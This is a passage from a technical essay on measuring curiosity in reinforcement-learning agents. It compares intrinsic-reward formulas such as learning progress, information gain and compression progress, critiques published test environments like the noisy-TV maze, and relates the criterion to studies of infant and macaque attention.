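Because the tester built the channels, they can generate as many unseen sequences as they like or calculate the expected error exactly, as above. They should score the old and new models on the same sequences. Otherwise, an agent's average error could drop only because it walked from the coin to the steady light, which is easier to predict.

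The measure still shows no progress during a plateau like the one in Tao and Barkeshli's experiments. A tester who suspects a plateau can compare errors over a longer stretch of training.

### Current error minus the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang start from a more ambitious reward, which is the improvement over everything the agent has observed so far:

$$R_t = \sum_{i \le t}\left[e_i(\theta_t) - e_i(\theta_{t+1})\right]$$

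This reward gives the agent little reason to keep watching random coin flips. Suppose the learner has seen ten ones and ten zeros, predicts 0.5, and now sees another 1. Moving its prediction to 0.55 lowers its squared error on the new flip by 0.0475 but raises its total squared error on the earlier twenty by 0.05, so the change earns no reward. However, the agent has to run its model over its entire history at every step.

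The sum of these rewards over a whole run, from step 0 to step $T$, is much simpler than the individual rewards. Without discounting, one can group the terms by observation:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\left[e_i(\theta_t) - e_i(\theta_{t+1})\right] = \sum_{i=0}^{T}\left[e_i(\theta_i) - e_i(\theta_{T+1})\right]$$

In the inner sum, every intermediate error is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last errors remain. Each observation therefore contributes the model's error when the observation arrived, minus the final model's error on it. If the agent discounts later rewards, an additional negative term remains, so the simple sum is an upper bound.

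The agent can't know its final model while it is still learning. Bhaskara and Wang therefore make two approximations: they replace the final model with one that has trained indefinitely, $\theta_\infty$, and they replace its error on the particular outcome with its average error over all outcomes that could have followed. The result is

$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - E\left[e(\theta_\infty)\right]$$

The subtracted quantity is the noise floor. Setting it to zero gives raw prediction error, which is correct when the world is deterministic and the model can learn it fully. Replacing it with $e_t(\theta_{t+1})$, the error on the same observation just after one training step, gives the improvement on that observation. In this sense, both rewards that Bhaskara and Wang attribute to Schmidhuber's 1991 papers are special cases that use different guesses for the noise floor.

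The formula measures how much the learner could still improve, not how much it has just improved. With the correct floor, an agent on a plateau would keep collecting reward until its breakthrough. The floor has to be specific to the learner. Bhaskara and Wang point out that a network of limited size has some error it cannot remove, and that subtracting this error steers the agent towards what it can learn in practice. For a secure pseudorandom generator, an ideal floor of zero would keep the agent there forever, while a realistic learner's floor is the same as for the coin.

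The agent doesn't know the floor for an unfamiliar channel in advance, so it has to estimate it. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network, the critic, alongside the world model. Each time the world model trains on an observation, the critic learns to predict the model's new error on that observation from the situation. They argue that this is easier than predicting the observation itself, because the critic only has to learn how hard a situation is. The critic can also transfer what it learns between similar situations. If it sets the floor too low for some noise, the agent keeps returning to that noise, and each visit gives the critic another example from which to correct its estimate. In their test, the critic's estimate for noise first came within 5 per cent of the true floor by step 400 of 35,000.

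However, the critic's target is again the model's error on an observation it has just trained on. In the coin example, the small learner's prediction keeps fluctuating around 0.5, so its error before each step averages 0.263, a little above the floor of 0.25. Just after the step, its error on the same flip averages 0.213. A critic that learned its target perfectly would subtract 0.213, leaving an average reward of 0.05 per flip, the same as one-step improvement gives. Subtracting the true floor instead would leave only 0.013.

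Bhaskara and Wang argue that a training step changes the error on noise by zero on average. This is roughly true for every flip except the one the model has just trained on. The critic removes the scatter in the one-step reward but not its bias. The bias is small when the learner takes small steps. If each step moves the prediction a hundredth of the way to the outcome, the bias is about 2 per cent of the error.

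The same substitution causes a problem during plateaus. If the model barely improves, its error just after a training step is close to its error just before, so the critic's estimate of the floor will approach the model's current error. The reward then disappears, even though the pattern is learnable.

Bhaskara and Wang also set negative rewards to zero, which lets a learner keep earning reward from uneven noise. If a coin lands heads four times in five and the learner correctly predicts 0.8, the learner's squared error is 0.04 on heads and 0.64 on tails, and the floor is 0.16. Subtracting the floor gives rewards of −0.12 and +0.48, which average zero over many flips. With the negative rewards set to zero, the coin yields an average of 0.096 per flip indefinitely. Their test would not have revealed this, because its noise consisted of 200 fair bits at a time, and the total error on that many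 fair bits hardly varies.

### Predicted earlier error minus current error

Hou and colleagues propose a related reward called Learning Progress Monitoring. The world model trains in rounds. A second network, the error model $g$, learns from stored errors to predict how badly the previous round's world model did in each situation. The reward compares that prediction with the current model's error on a new observation:

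$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t(\theta_\tau)$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the current observation and action, $\theta_\tau$ is the world model after the latest round, and MSE is its mean squared error over all components of the next observation, such as the pixels of an image. The agent calculates this error before the model trains on the new observation. This avoids the false gain in the coin example and is the most important difference from the critic's method. The agent also keeps negative rewards, so chance gains and losses can cancel.

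The drawback is that the reward varies widely from flip to flip. If we leave out the logarithm for simplicity, the error model would predict an error of 0.16 for the coin that lands heads four times in five, and the reward would be +0.12 after heads and −0.48 after tails. Scoring the current world model and an older copy on the same new flip would give differences close to zero. Hou and colleagues consider that alternative and reject it for theoretical reasons.

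Using the logarithm of the error causes a different problem, because it rewards proportional improvement. When the small learner watches the steady light, its error shrinks by 19 per cent at every step, so the logarithm falls by 0.21 each time. Moving its prediction from 0.99 to 0.991 therefore earns as much reward as moving it from 0.5 to 0.55, and in principle a trivial pattern keeps producing reward indefinitely. Real networks probably stop improving before this matters much. When Hou and colleagues repeatedly showed their system the same image of a digit, the reward reached zero after about 150 steps.

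#### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues describe their reward as "a monotone indicator" of information gain. If that were right, a larger reward would always go with a larger information gain. Their theorem concerns a learner with prior probabilities $p(\theta)$ over possible models, which it updates on a data set $D$. They assume independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise and then take the log-likelihood of the data under a model to be $-c\log\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)$ plus a constant, with $c$ positive. The reward in the theorem is

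$$r = E_{p(\theta)}\left[\log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta)\right] - \log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta_D)$$

where $\theta_D$ is a model fitted to the data, in practice the one that makes the data most probable.

The proof is short. The assumption about the likelihood turns the reward into $1/c$ times the log-likelihood under the fitted model minus its average under the prior. The fitted model does at least as well as the average model after updating. The average under the prior, in turn, is at most $\log p(D)$, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Together these give

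$$r \ge \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{IG}$$

where IG is the information gain. Hou and colleagues also show that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and that the reverse holds if models with different errors give the data different likelihoods. For $n$ observations with Gaussian noise whose variance equals the model's mean squared error, $c$ is $n/2$.

A lower bound and a shared zero do not show that the reward rises with information gain. Suppose there are two possible models, $c$ is 1, and the logarithms are to base 2. One learner starts out thinking the models equally likely, and the data favour the better one by a million to one. Its reward is about 10, but it gains only 1 bit of information because it had only 1 bit of uncertainty. Another learner starts out giving the better model one chance in a hundred, and the data favour that model by a hundred to one. Its reward is about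 6.6 and its information gain is 2.3 bits. The learner with the larger reward has gained less information, so the word "monotone" is wrong. The theorem guarantees that a small reward means a small information gain, but not that a large reward means a large one.

The theorem also analyses a different reward from the one the agent receives. The theorem's reward is computed from the same data used to fit the model, so it can't be negative. The working agent's reward is computed from new observations and is often negative on noise.

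A second theorem is meant to show why the agent needs the average error of earlier models. According to the theorem, comparing the fitted model with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the information gain is positive. A negative reward would require the earlier model to make the data more probable than the fitted model does. This is impossible if the agent fits the model that makes the data most probable, as Hou and colleagues recommend.

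### Information gain

Information gain measures a change in beliefs, so it needs a learner that assigns probabilities to hypotheses. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with software demonstrations of idealised learning agents, defines it as the fall in entropy, or uncertainty, of those probabilities. If $w$ is the learner's set of probabilities and $x$ an observation, then

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H(w) - H(w \mid x)$$

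Hou and colleagues instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old probabilities to the new. The two definitions agree on average but can differ for a single observation. Suppose a learner is 90 per cent sure of one hypothesis, and an observation leaves it undecided between that hypothesis and its rival. Its uncertainty has risen by about 0.53 bits, which is a loss under the first definition, but under the second it has gained 0.74 bits because its beliefs have changed.

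*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that maximizes information gain and shows that the agent "does not consider noise to be information". Orseau's earlier agent sought high-entropy observations instead. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he explains that the earlier agent works only in deterministic worlds and that elsewhere "it may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

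The reason becomes clear when the entropy of the next observation is split into two parts. Let $\nu$ be a hypothesis, $w_\nu$ its probability, and $\xi$ the learner's overall prediction, which averages the predictions of all hypotheses by their probabilities. Then

$$H(\xi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu) + \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$$

The first sum is the randomness that would remain if the learner knew which hypothesis was true. *AIXIjs* shows that the second is the expected information gain, which is large when the hypotheses make different predictions. An agent that seeks entropy seeks the total of the two, so it cannot distinguish randomness from its own ignorance.

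Suppose an agent thinks a channel is equally likely to be a fair coin or a coin that always lands heads. The entropy of the next flip is 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 is randomness and 0.31 is expected information gain. If the coin then lands tails, the agent knows it is fair. Further flips have zero expected information gain, so an agent that seeks information has no reason to stay. An agent that seeks entropy has more reason to stay than before, because the entropy of the next flip has risen to 1 bit.

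In a deterministic world, the first sum is zero and both agents have the same goal. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that, in every deterministic world a computer could simulate, both agents eventually act optimally by their own standards.

Information gain also handles the coin with an unknown bias sensibly. If the learner starts with every bias equally likely, the first flip provides 0.28 bits on average. After $n$ flips, the next provides roughly $0.72/n$ bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit after a hundred flips. The agent can always learn more about the exact bias, but further flips are soon hardly worth the time.

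These good results depend on the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a learner treats every possible sequence of a thousand flips as a separate hypothesis, all equally likely. Each flip then rules out half of the remaining sequences, so the learner gains a full bit of information every time, but its predictions of the next flip never improve. To avoid this, it needs to put most of its belief in hypotheses that are much simpler than the data, such as "this is a fair coin".

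Computation is the other difficulty. Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues (2019), in *Receding Horizon Curiosity*, used a case where the calculation is feasible: a model that is linear in its unknown parameters, with Gaussian noise and Gaussian beliefs. The remaining uncertainty then depends on a covariance matrix, which updates as

$$\Sigma_*^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} + \beta\,\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi$$

where $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_*$ are the covariance before and after, $\Phi$ describes the situations the agent visits, and $\beta$ is the precision of the observations. The outcomes do not appear in the formula. The agent can therefore work out how informative a planned route will be before taking it, although Schultheis and colleagues still found the optimisation expensive for larger models. The drawback is that the calculated uncertainty shrinks just as fast when the linear model is wrong and its predictions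 are not improving.

Neural networks do not usually keep probabilities over hypotheses, so engineers use approximations. Schmidhuber describes a 1995 version in which the reward was the divergence between the network's predicted probabilities before and after an observation. This can go wrong in the same way as one-step improvement. The small learner's move from 0.5 to 0.55 earns about 0.007 bits. Because a divergence is never negative, a later move back to 0.5 adds to that reward instead of cancelling it. A learner that keeps taking steps of the same size will collect reward from the coin indefinitely.

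### Compression progress

A learner that predicts well can also describe its observations briefly, because it can give short codes to likely events. Schmidhuber's preferred measure is the number of bits a learner saves when it improves:

$$r_{t+1} = L_{t+1}(p_t) - L_{t+1}(p_{t+1})$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the old and new compressors, and $L_{t+1}(p)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs to describe the agent's observations and actions up to time $t+1$. Both compressors have to describe the same history, because if each described only the history available at its own time, the newer one would have more to describe and could need more bits despite being the better compressor.

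The coin gives almost no reward when the history is long. The learner described earlier has seen ten ones and ten zeros, and after another 1 it moves its prediction from 0.5 to 0.55. The 21 flips take 21 bits to describe at 0.5 and 21.007 at 0.55, so the change makes the description slightly longer. If all 21 observations had been ones, the same change would have saved almost 3 bits.

Even with a long history, a network that can grow large enough could memorise the flips and then appear to describe them in zero bits. Schmidhuber's basic definition prevents this by making $L$ the length of a complete program that reproduces the history. The program must then include any memorised flips, so memorising them saves no bits. Measuring only a network's prediction error on its history removes this safeguard.

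Unlike the other measures, compression progress can reward a discovery about old observations. Schmidhuber's example is the law of gravity, a short rule that shortens the description of many falling apples already recorded. He separates the compressor from the controller so that the compressor can keep improving its compression of the stored history, possibly while the agent sleeps. A test that records only which channel an agent is watching would miss this kind of learning.

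The separation can delay the reward until long after the action that made it possible, because evaluating a compressor on the whole history can take many time steps, and so can improving it. The controller then has to work out which action led to the reward. Schmidhuber lists measuring progress with less computation, without frequent evaluations of the whole history, as a problem for future work.

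### Comparing the measures

A tester should not judge an agent by the reward it was built with. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error, for example, will score highly by watching random coin flips. For channels that the tester has built, improvement on fresh observations is the best measure, because the tester can supply the extra observations and the calculation doesn't depend on the agent's design. The training run should be long enough to reveal delayed progress.

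In the table, the trivial channel is the steady light, the learnable channel is the flashing light with its twenty-step sequence, and the random channel is the fair coin.

| Measure | Trivial channel | Learnable channel | Random channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | Falls to zero | High until learned | Stays high |
| Improvement on the observation just seen | Falls to zero | Positive until learned | Stays positive if the learner's steps do not shrink |
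| Improvement on fresh observations | Falls to zero | Positive while predictions improve, zero on a plateau | Zero on average, with a lot of scatter |
| Current error minus the true noise floor | Falls to zero | Positive until learned, even on a plateau | Close to zero |
| Current error minus the critic's estimate | Falls to zero | Positive while the model improves, can vanish on a plateau | Small but positive, depending on step size |
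| Predicted earlier error minus current error | Can persist because of the logarithm | Positive while predictions improve, zero on a plateau | About zero on average, with a lot of scatter |
| Information gain | Falls to zero | Positive until the hypotheses are settled | Falls to zero if the hypotheses are suitable |
| Compression progress | Falls to zero | Positive whenever the description gets shorter | About zero if the program's length counts |

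## Building an environment that separates curious agents from others

Besides a measure of learning progress, a tester needs an environment where the agent can choose between something trivial, something learnable and something random, all equally easy to reach. Few published environments offer such a choice, and the best-known one was built around noise alone.

### The television in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on 54 environments, most of them video games, with raw prediction error as the intrinsic reward. In theory, such agents should get stuck on random events. They did not get stuck in the games, so Burda and colleagues built an environment to make them get stuck.

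Burda and colleagues used a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room furthest from the start. The maze gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward. An agent with only this reward never found the goal, while an agent that also had the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long enough training.

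The agent in this maze therefore controlled the noise, which is a problem for agents that ignore only what they can't control. Hou and colleagues used a simulated car in a valley, divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins, and counted how many each agent reached. An agent that ignored only what it couldn't control reached 91 per cent of them. When they added a control that froze the car and displayed random numbers, the same kind of agent reached only 13 per cent.

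A noisy television tests only whether an agent leaves noise, which is half of Schmidhuber's criterion. An agent that seeks low prediction error, and so would stay in Schmidhuber's dark room, would pass this test without being curious.

### Three kinds of region, equally easy to reach

A tester can start the agent at a central point with identical routes to several rooms. Some rooms show a trivial pattern, some a learnable one and some noise. The tester rearranges the rooms for every run so that he or she doesn't mistake a habit of turning left for curiosity. Several rooms should be learnable, so that an agent that has mastered one has a reason to leave it.

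*World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) used a similar layout, with four equal rooms around a central one. The agent sees only the 5-by-5 block of cells around it, and each episode lasts 400 steps. In the first experiment, one room held an object that stayed still during an episode but started somewhere new each time. Another held a white-noise object, which jumped to a random cell of its room at every step. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error had the noise object in view for 158 steps per episode on average, and the still object for 0.1. The paper's own reward measures how much the latest observation improves a prediction of what the agent will see some steps later. When the prediction looked four steps ahead, the agent trained on this reward had the noise object in view for 1.4 steps and the still object for 300.

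Although the rooms were equal, the agent probably didn't see the two objects equally often. A randomly moving agent saw the noise object for 25 steps and the still one for 14. These figures vary widely between runs, but a difference in this direction makes sense because an object that jumps around its room soon lands in view, while a still one remains hidden until the agent comes close. A tester would be unlikely to notice this imbalance without running a random agent.

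Azar and colleagues treat the 300 steps as a success, but their experiment can't show whether the agent leaves what it has mastered. The agent first saw the still object at about step 41 and could know where it was for the rest of the episode. It spent most of the remaining time looking at something it could already predict. The other rooms offered nothing to learn, so this doesn't count against the agent.

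*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano et al., 2020) makes access to different behaviours nearly equal by fixing the agent in the centre of a room, where it can only turn. Each quarter of the room contains one kind of behaviour, and the agent can see at most one behaviour at a time. In the main version, one quarter has a ball that stays still, one has a ball that moves back and forth, one has a ball that moves at random, and the last has a more complex behaviour, such as one ball chasing another. This room tests both halves of the criterion, because the first two balls soon become trivial and the third is noise. In a harder version, three of the four quarters contain noise.

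Kim and colleagues rewarded their agent for how much its current model improved on a slowly updated average of earlier ones. They tried eight complex behaviours in the main version. Their agent learned from fewer observations than every rival in seven of them and ended with the lowest error in six. However, the error bars come from the best five of ten runs, so they don't show how often the method fails.

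The regions should also look alike to an agent that has learned nothing yet. *curiosity-three-regions* does not meet this condition. Its noise has a variance of 0.25, while the values in its learnable region have a variance of 4, so the learnable region starts with about sixteen times as much squared error. An agent rewarded for raw error would therefore go there, as would an agent rewarded for improvement, and it would need roughly 3,500 visits in a run of only 5,000 steps to bring the error down to the level of the noise. Both agents would very likely produce the same order of visits: learnable first, noise second, trivial last. The test can't distinguish them, although it would if the noise varied as much as the learnable values.

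The same run is also too short to show whether the agent leaves a learnable region after mastering it, because the average squared error there was still 0.77 at the end.

### Where the agent goes and what it learns

A tester should separately record the share of time the agent spends in each region and the error of its world model on the learnable regions. The tester measures this error by querying the model directly, wherever the agent is. Azar and colleagues do something similar when they train a separate network to read the positions of objects from the agent's internal state. They block that network's training signal from reaching the agent, so the measurement doesn't change what the agent learns.

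Both outcomes need baselines. A random walk shows what an agent achieves without curiosity. An informed baseline, which is given facts the agent would have to discover, shows how much better the agent could do.

The 30 by 30 grid world of Bhaskara and Wang has both outcomes and both baselines. Each of the 450 cells in the left half always shows the same image of 200 black or white pixels. Neighbouring cells show shifted copies of the same image, so the world model can learn about one cell from another. In the right half, new coin flips determine all 200 pixels each time the agent visits a cell. The agent starts in the middle of the grid, just on the noisy side, and moves one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. The world model predicts each cell's image from its row and column. A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of $0.5\sqrt{200} \approx 7.07$ in either half, so the two halves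 look equally hard at the start.

Bhaskara and Wang ran each reward five times. Besides the rewards based on error, they tried visit counting and random network distillation. Visit counting gives a smaller reward for a cell the more often the agent has visited it. In random network distillation, a network learns to imitate a second network with fixed random weights, and its remaining error indicates that an input is unfamiliar. One version received the agent's position, and the other received the image. The informed baseline uses the true noise floor instead of the critic's estimate.

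| Reward | Final error in the learnable half | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate (network) | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate (lookup table) | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation, position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
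| Visit counting | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, image | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The agent rewarded for raw error ended with a model no better than guessing. The network critic did best among the methods without inside knowledge and was also the fastest. Its error fell below 3.0 by step 13,400, compared with step 21,700 for random network distillation on positions and step 34,400 for one-step improvement. All five runs of the network critic ended with lower error than the best of the five random walks.

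Agents that spent more time in the learnable half did not always learn better models. The agent with the lookup-table critic spent less than a third of its late steps there but had one of the best models, while the visit-counting agent spent well over half of its late steps there and had one of the worst. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result of visit counting to time lost on noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the random walk spent even more of its late steps on noise and ended with less than half the error. Which cells the agent visited in the learnable half, or in what order, may have mattered more. For example, the network trained on one cell at a time and may have forgotten some images while the agent was elsewhere.

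The grid contains no trivial region, and even the informed agent hadn't mastered the learnable half by the end. Like the television, the grid therefore tests only whether an agent avoids noise.

### Why a random walk beat one-step improvement

The random walk did well partly because of the layout. The learnable half begins next to the starting cell and nothing blocks the way, so in the long run a random walk spends about half its time there. Bhaskara and Wang point out that a random walk would do much worse in a maze where the agent had to follow a long route to reach anything learnable.

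The agent rewarded for one-step improvement lost this advantage. It keeps receiving a small reward for noise, and it spent only 14.6 per cent of its early steps in the learnable half. Its simple controller looks one cell ahead and moves at random 30 per cent of the time, but the informed agent had the same controller and spent 95.3 per cent of its late steps in the right place. The reward is therefore the more likely cause, though a tester could not have distinguished its effect from the controller's without the informed baseline.

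Each of these two agents had only five runs. The random walk ended with the lower error in four of the five pairs, and a t-test on the ten results gives a p-value of about 0.06. It is reasonably clear that one-step improvement didn't help in this grid, but less clear that it did harm.

A reward that loses to a random walk here might beat one in a maze, even if the agent spent just as much time on noise. "Better than random" therefore means little without a description of the layout. A tester can make results from different layouts easier to compare by placing each agent on a scale between the two baselines:

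$$\text{score} = \frac{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{agent}}}{E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{informed}}}$$

Here $E$ is the final error in the learnable regions. The random walk scores 0 and the informed baseline scores 1. In the grid, the network critic scores 0.80, random network distillation on positions 0.21, and one-step improvement −0.97. If the two baselines have almost the same error, curiosity can make too little difference, and the tester should change the environment.

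### Learning Progress Monitoring in images, mazes and games

Hou and colleagues tested their reward, Learning Progress Monitoring, in several environments of increasing difficulty. The simplest used images of handwritten digits. A picture of a zero was always followed by the same picture, while a picture of a one was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. A competing method that estimates the amount of noise separately took about 400 steps and gave the two cases different rewards until then. Another method, which rewards states that seem far from those the agent remembers, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

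This experiment includes a trivial pattern and noise, the two things a curious agent should leave. But it has no agent choosing between them and nothing that takes long to learn, so a reward that was always zero would have passed.

The second environment was a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit, and Hou and colleagues ran each method ten times. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph instead of its normal view whenever it chose to stand still. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340. Hou and colleagues write that it did so in every version, but their figures contradict this. In the version without noise, the method that rewards distance from remembered states did best, with 1,276, while Learning Progress Monitoring's reported overall average of 1,347.6 implies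 that it visited about 1,269.

The simulated car gave a similar result. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring reached 76.5 per cent of the 100 bins, and four other methods reached more. With noise, it reached the most, at 67 per cent against 61 for the next best method, but there were only five runs and their results varied widely. The method seems to explore less than some others when there is no noise, but to lose less of its exploration when noise is added.

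Hou and colleagues also tested three Atari video games, each with and without noise, this time rewarding the agents for their game score as well. Learning Progress Monitoring had the best average score in four of the six cases. With noise, its score fell by 3.9 per cent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The rival that had done best in *Space Invaders* without noise scored zero with it.

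These results are good evidence that the method copes with noise, but weaker evidence that it is curious in Schmidhuber's sense. The number of places an agent visits is a poor measure of how well it can predict them, and a game score measures success at the game. In the games, the noise appeared only when the agent chose to do nothing, so an agent that kept playing to score points would have avoided it without recognising it as noise. Hou and colleagues also do not list a randomly moving agent among their baselines, so it is hard to tell how much of the maze coverage required curiosity.

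### Testing whether an agent leaves what it has mastered

The simplest way to give an agent equal access to everything is to have it choose from a list instead of moving through a space. In *Comparing Reinforcement Learning Methods for Computational Curiosity through Behavioural Analysis*, Ady and Pilarski offered an agent three options at every step: a constant value, a random value and a value that followed a slow wave. As expected, the agent rewarded for the size of its error preferred the random option. The agent rewarded for learning progress favoured the wave only in short bursts around its peaks and troughs, because its estimate of the constant kept improving, though by ever smaller amounts.

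This learner could not learn the shape of the wave, the option labelled "learnable". It stored a single running estimate for each option and had no information about the time, so it could only follow the wave as it changed. The result therefore doesn't show that the learner would stay with a trivial pattern when offered one it could learn.

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) develops the idea into a stricter test. At each step the agent samples one of four numbers, and a separate learner keeps an estimate of each. One number is constant, two vary randomly around a fixed average, and the fourth drifts a little at every step. A good agent tries all four and soon drops the constant. It drops the two noisy numbers once it knows their average, then mostly samples the drifting one, because any estimate of it goes out of date. An agent fails if it keeps sampling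 either the constant or the noisy numbers.

In a second version, the numbers change roles after 50,000 steps without warning, and the constant starts to drift. This tests whether the agent still checks numbers it has given up on. Linke and colleagues report the agent's choices and the error of its estimates separately.

Linke and colleagues compared 14 rewards and found that the result often depended on the learner. One reward was the size of the change in the learner's estimate. When the learner always moved a fixed fraction of the way towards each sample, this reward drew the agent to the noisy numbers. They then used a learner that takes smaller steps when its errors keep changing sign. With this learner, the same reward led the agent to the drifting number and produced the lowest average error of all, 0.108.

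A reward based on the change in average error between two windows of time did badly. With the fixed-step learner, only one of twelve window settings produced the right behaviour, and none did with the adaptive learner. However, Linke and colleagues rewarded the size of this change whether the error had fallen or risen, so the agent was also rewarded for chance fluctuations on the noisy numbers. A reward that was positive for falls and negative for rises would avoid that problem, but the agent would on average get no reward for following a drifting number, because the error on it settles at a steady level.

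In the four-number problem, agents differ more in their choices than in their errors. With the adaptive learner, the agent given the window-based reward chose almost evenly among the four numbers, yet its error of 0.124 was only about 15 per cent above the lowest. Linke and colleagues therefore also built a problem with eight numbers, which leaves more room for differences in error.

Linke and colleagues think an agent is doing well if it keeps following a drift, but Azar and colleagues treat a similar kind of drift as a distraction. In one of their experiments, an object that moved one cell at a time in random directions was meant to distract agents from a still object in another room. Agents with horizons of one and two steps watched the moving object for more than 350 of the 400 steps. The agent with a horizon of four steps watched it for 0.4 steps and the still object for about 290.

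The disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. A wandering object follows a simple rule, and an agent that has learned the rule can't improve it by watching longer. But the agent does find out where the object is now, and it loses that knowledge when it looks away. Schmidhuber's criterion concerns regularities, so a tester applying it should either leave out wandering objects or state in advance whether tracking them counts as learning.

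A tester who picks the best horizon for each environment also makes the reward look more reliable than it is. A horizon of four steps solved the problem of the wandering object, but longer horizons did worse in a maze that Azar and colleagues also built. Agents with horizons of one and two often reached the last room, while those with horizons of five and ten never did. Linke and colleagues chose the best settings for each reward from about 50,000 combinations, using an error that the agent could not observe. They disclose this and explain that a reward that fails even with ideal settings has a real flaw. Success under those conditions is less informative.

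### A checklist of faults

| Fault in the test | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal distance or exposure | A random agent sees one region much more than another | Change the layout, or compare every agent's time with the random agent's |
| Learnable region starts with more error than the noise | An agent rewarded for raw error prefers the learnable region | Match the starting errors |
| Noise is easy to avoid | Even an agent rewarded for raw error rarely meets it | Make the noise as easy to reach as everything else |
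| Noise costs the agent points in a task | Agents stop avoiding it when the task reward is gone | Test with the intrinsic reward alone |
| No trivial region | An agent that seeks low error passes | Add patterns that the agent soon masters |
| "Learnable" region is too hard for this agent | A learner of the same kind fails even when it trains only there | Use an easier pattern or a larger budget |
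| Run is too short | Error in the learnable region is still falling at the end | Continue well past the point of mastery |
| Nothing left to learn | The agent has mastered every region and then settles in one | Add new learnable regions, or stop counting time at that point |
| Too little room for improvement | The random walk does almost as well as the informed baseline | Add regions or make routes longer |
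| Reward tuned to the test | Success disappears with a slightly different window, horizon or layout | Choose settings in one set of worlds and test in another |
| Selective reporting | Averages or error bars leave out some runs | Report every run |

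## Checking the criterion against infants, adults and other animals

The same kind of test can check the criterion itself. Most people would call infants, adults and monkeys curious. If these groups stay with learnable patterns and leave both trivial patterns and noise, Schmidhuber's criterion describes something people already recognise as curiosity. If they don't, either they are less curious than most people think or the criterion leaves something out.

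### Infants and monkeys that look away

Infants can't say what interests them, so psychologists record how long infants look at things. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed animated boxes to 42 infants aged seven and eight months. A box opened and closed every two seconds and sometimes contained a toy. Each box had its own fixed probability of containing the toy, from 0 to 1. The sequence continued until the infant looked away for a full second.

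Kidd and colleagues used a simple statistical learner to measure how surprising each opening was. It counts how often the toy has appeared and estimates the probability $p$ of each outcome at the next opening. The surprise of an outcome is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an outcome with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit. After ten openings that all showed the toy, the learner estimates the probability of an empty box as one in twelve. An empty box would then have a surprise of about 3.6 bits, and another toy about 0.13 bits.

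The infants were most likely to look away at very predictable and very surprising openings, and least likely at openings that carried about 1.25 bits of information. An opening one standard deviation from the average surprise raised the chance of looking away by only about 5 per cent, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each. When the statistical learner also tracked which toy tended to follow which, a deviation of the same size raised the chance of looking away by 43 per cent.

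Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, ran a similar experiment with five male rhesus macaques, each of which watched 80 sequences. The monkeys received a little water every 1.5 seconds wherever they looked. They were least likely to look away at moderately surprising events and quickest to look at them. Both results held after correcting for other influences such as the distance between one object and the next, although the result for looking away held only narrowly (p = 0.04). Unlike the infants' result, neither held when the statistical learner tracked the order of events.

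### Why a preference for middling surprise is not enough

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the widespread preference for intermediate complexity may come from a preference for learning progress. This is possible, but the experiments with boxes can't show it.

Every sequence in Kidd and colleagues' first experiment was a series of coin flips with a fixed bias. If a box contains the toy half the time, the statistical learner soon assigns the two outcomes about equal probability, so each opening carries about one bit. This is close to the 1.25 bits at which the infants were least likely to look away. The curve therefore suggests that infants would keep watching the flips of a fair coin, even though they are noise.

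The very surprising openings came from a different sort of box, one whose sequence was otherwise predictable, because an outcome can only be rare if the other outcome is common. An infant who looked away when a box opened empty after ten toys in a row was leaving a nearly trivial pattern. The right-hand side of the curve is therefore not evidence that infants avoid noise, although it seems to be.

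A partly learnable pattern, like the coin that lands heads four times in five, is more revealing. Once observers have learned the bias, they should keep watching if they like middling uncertainty and leave if they like learning progress. The experiment has to continue after they have learned it, and it should also offer pure noise.

### Infants and information gain

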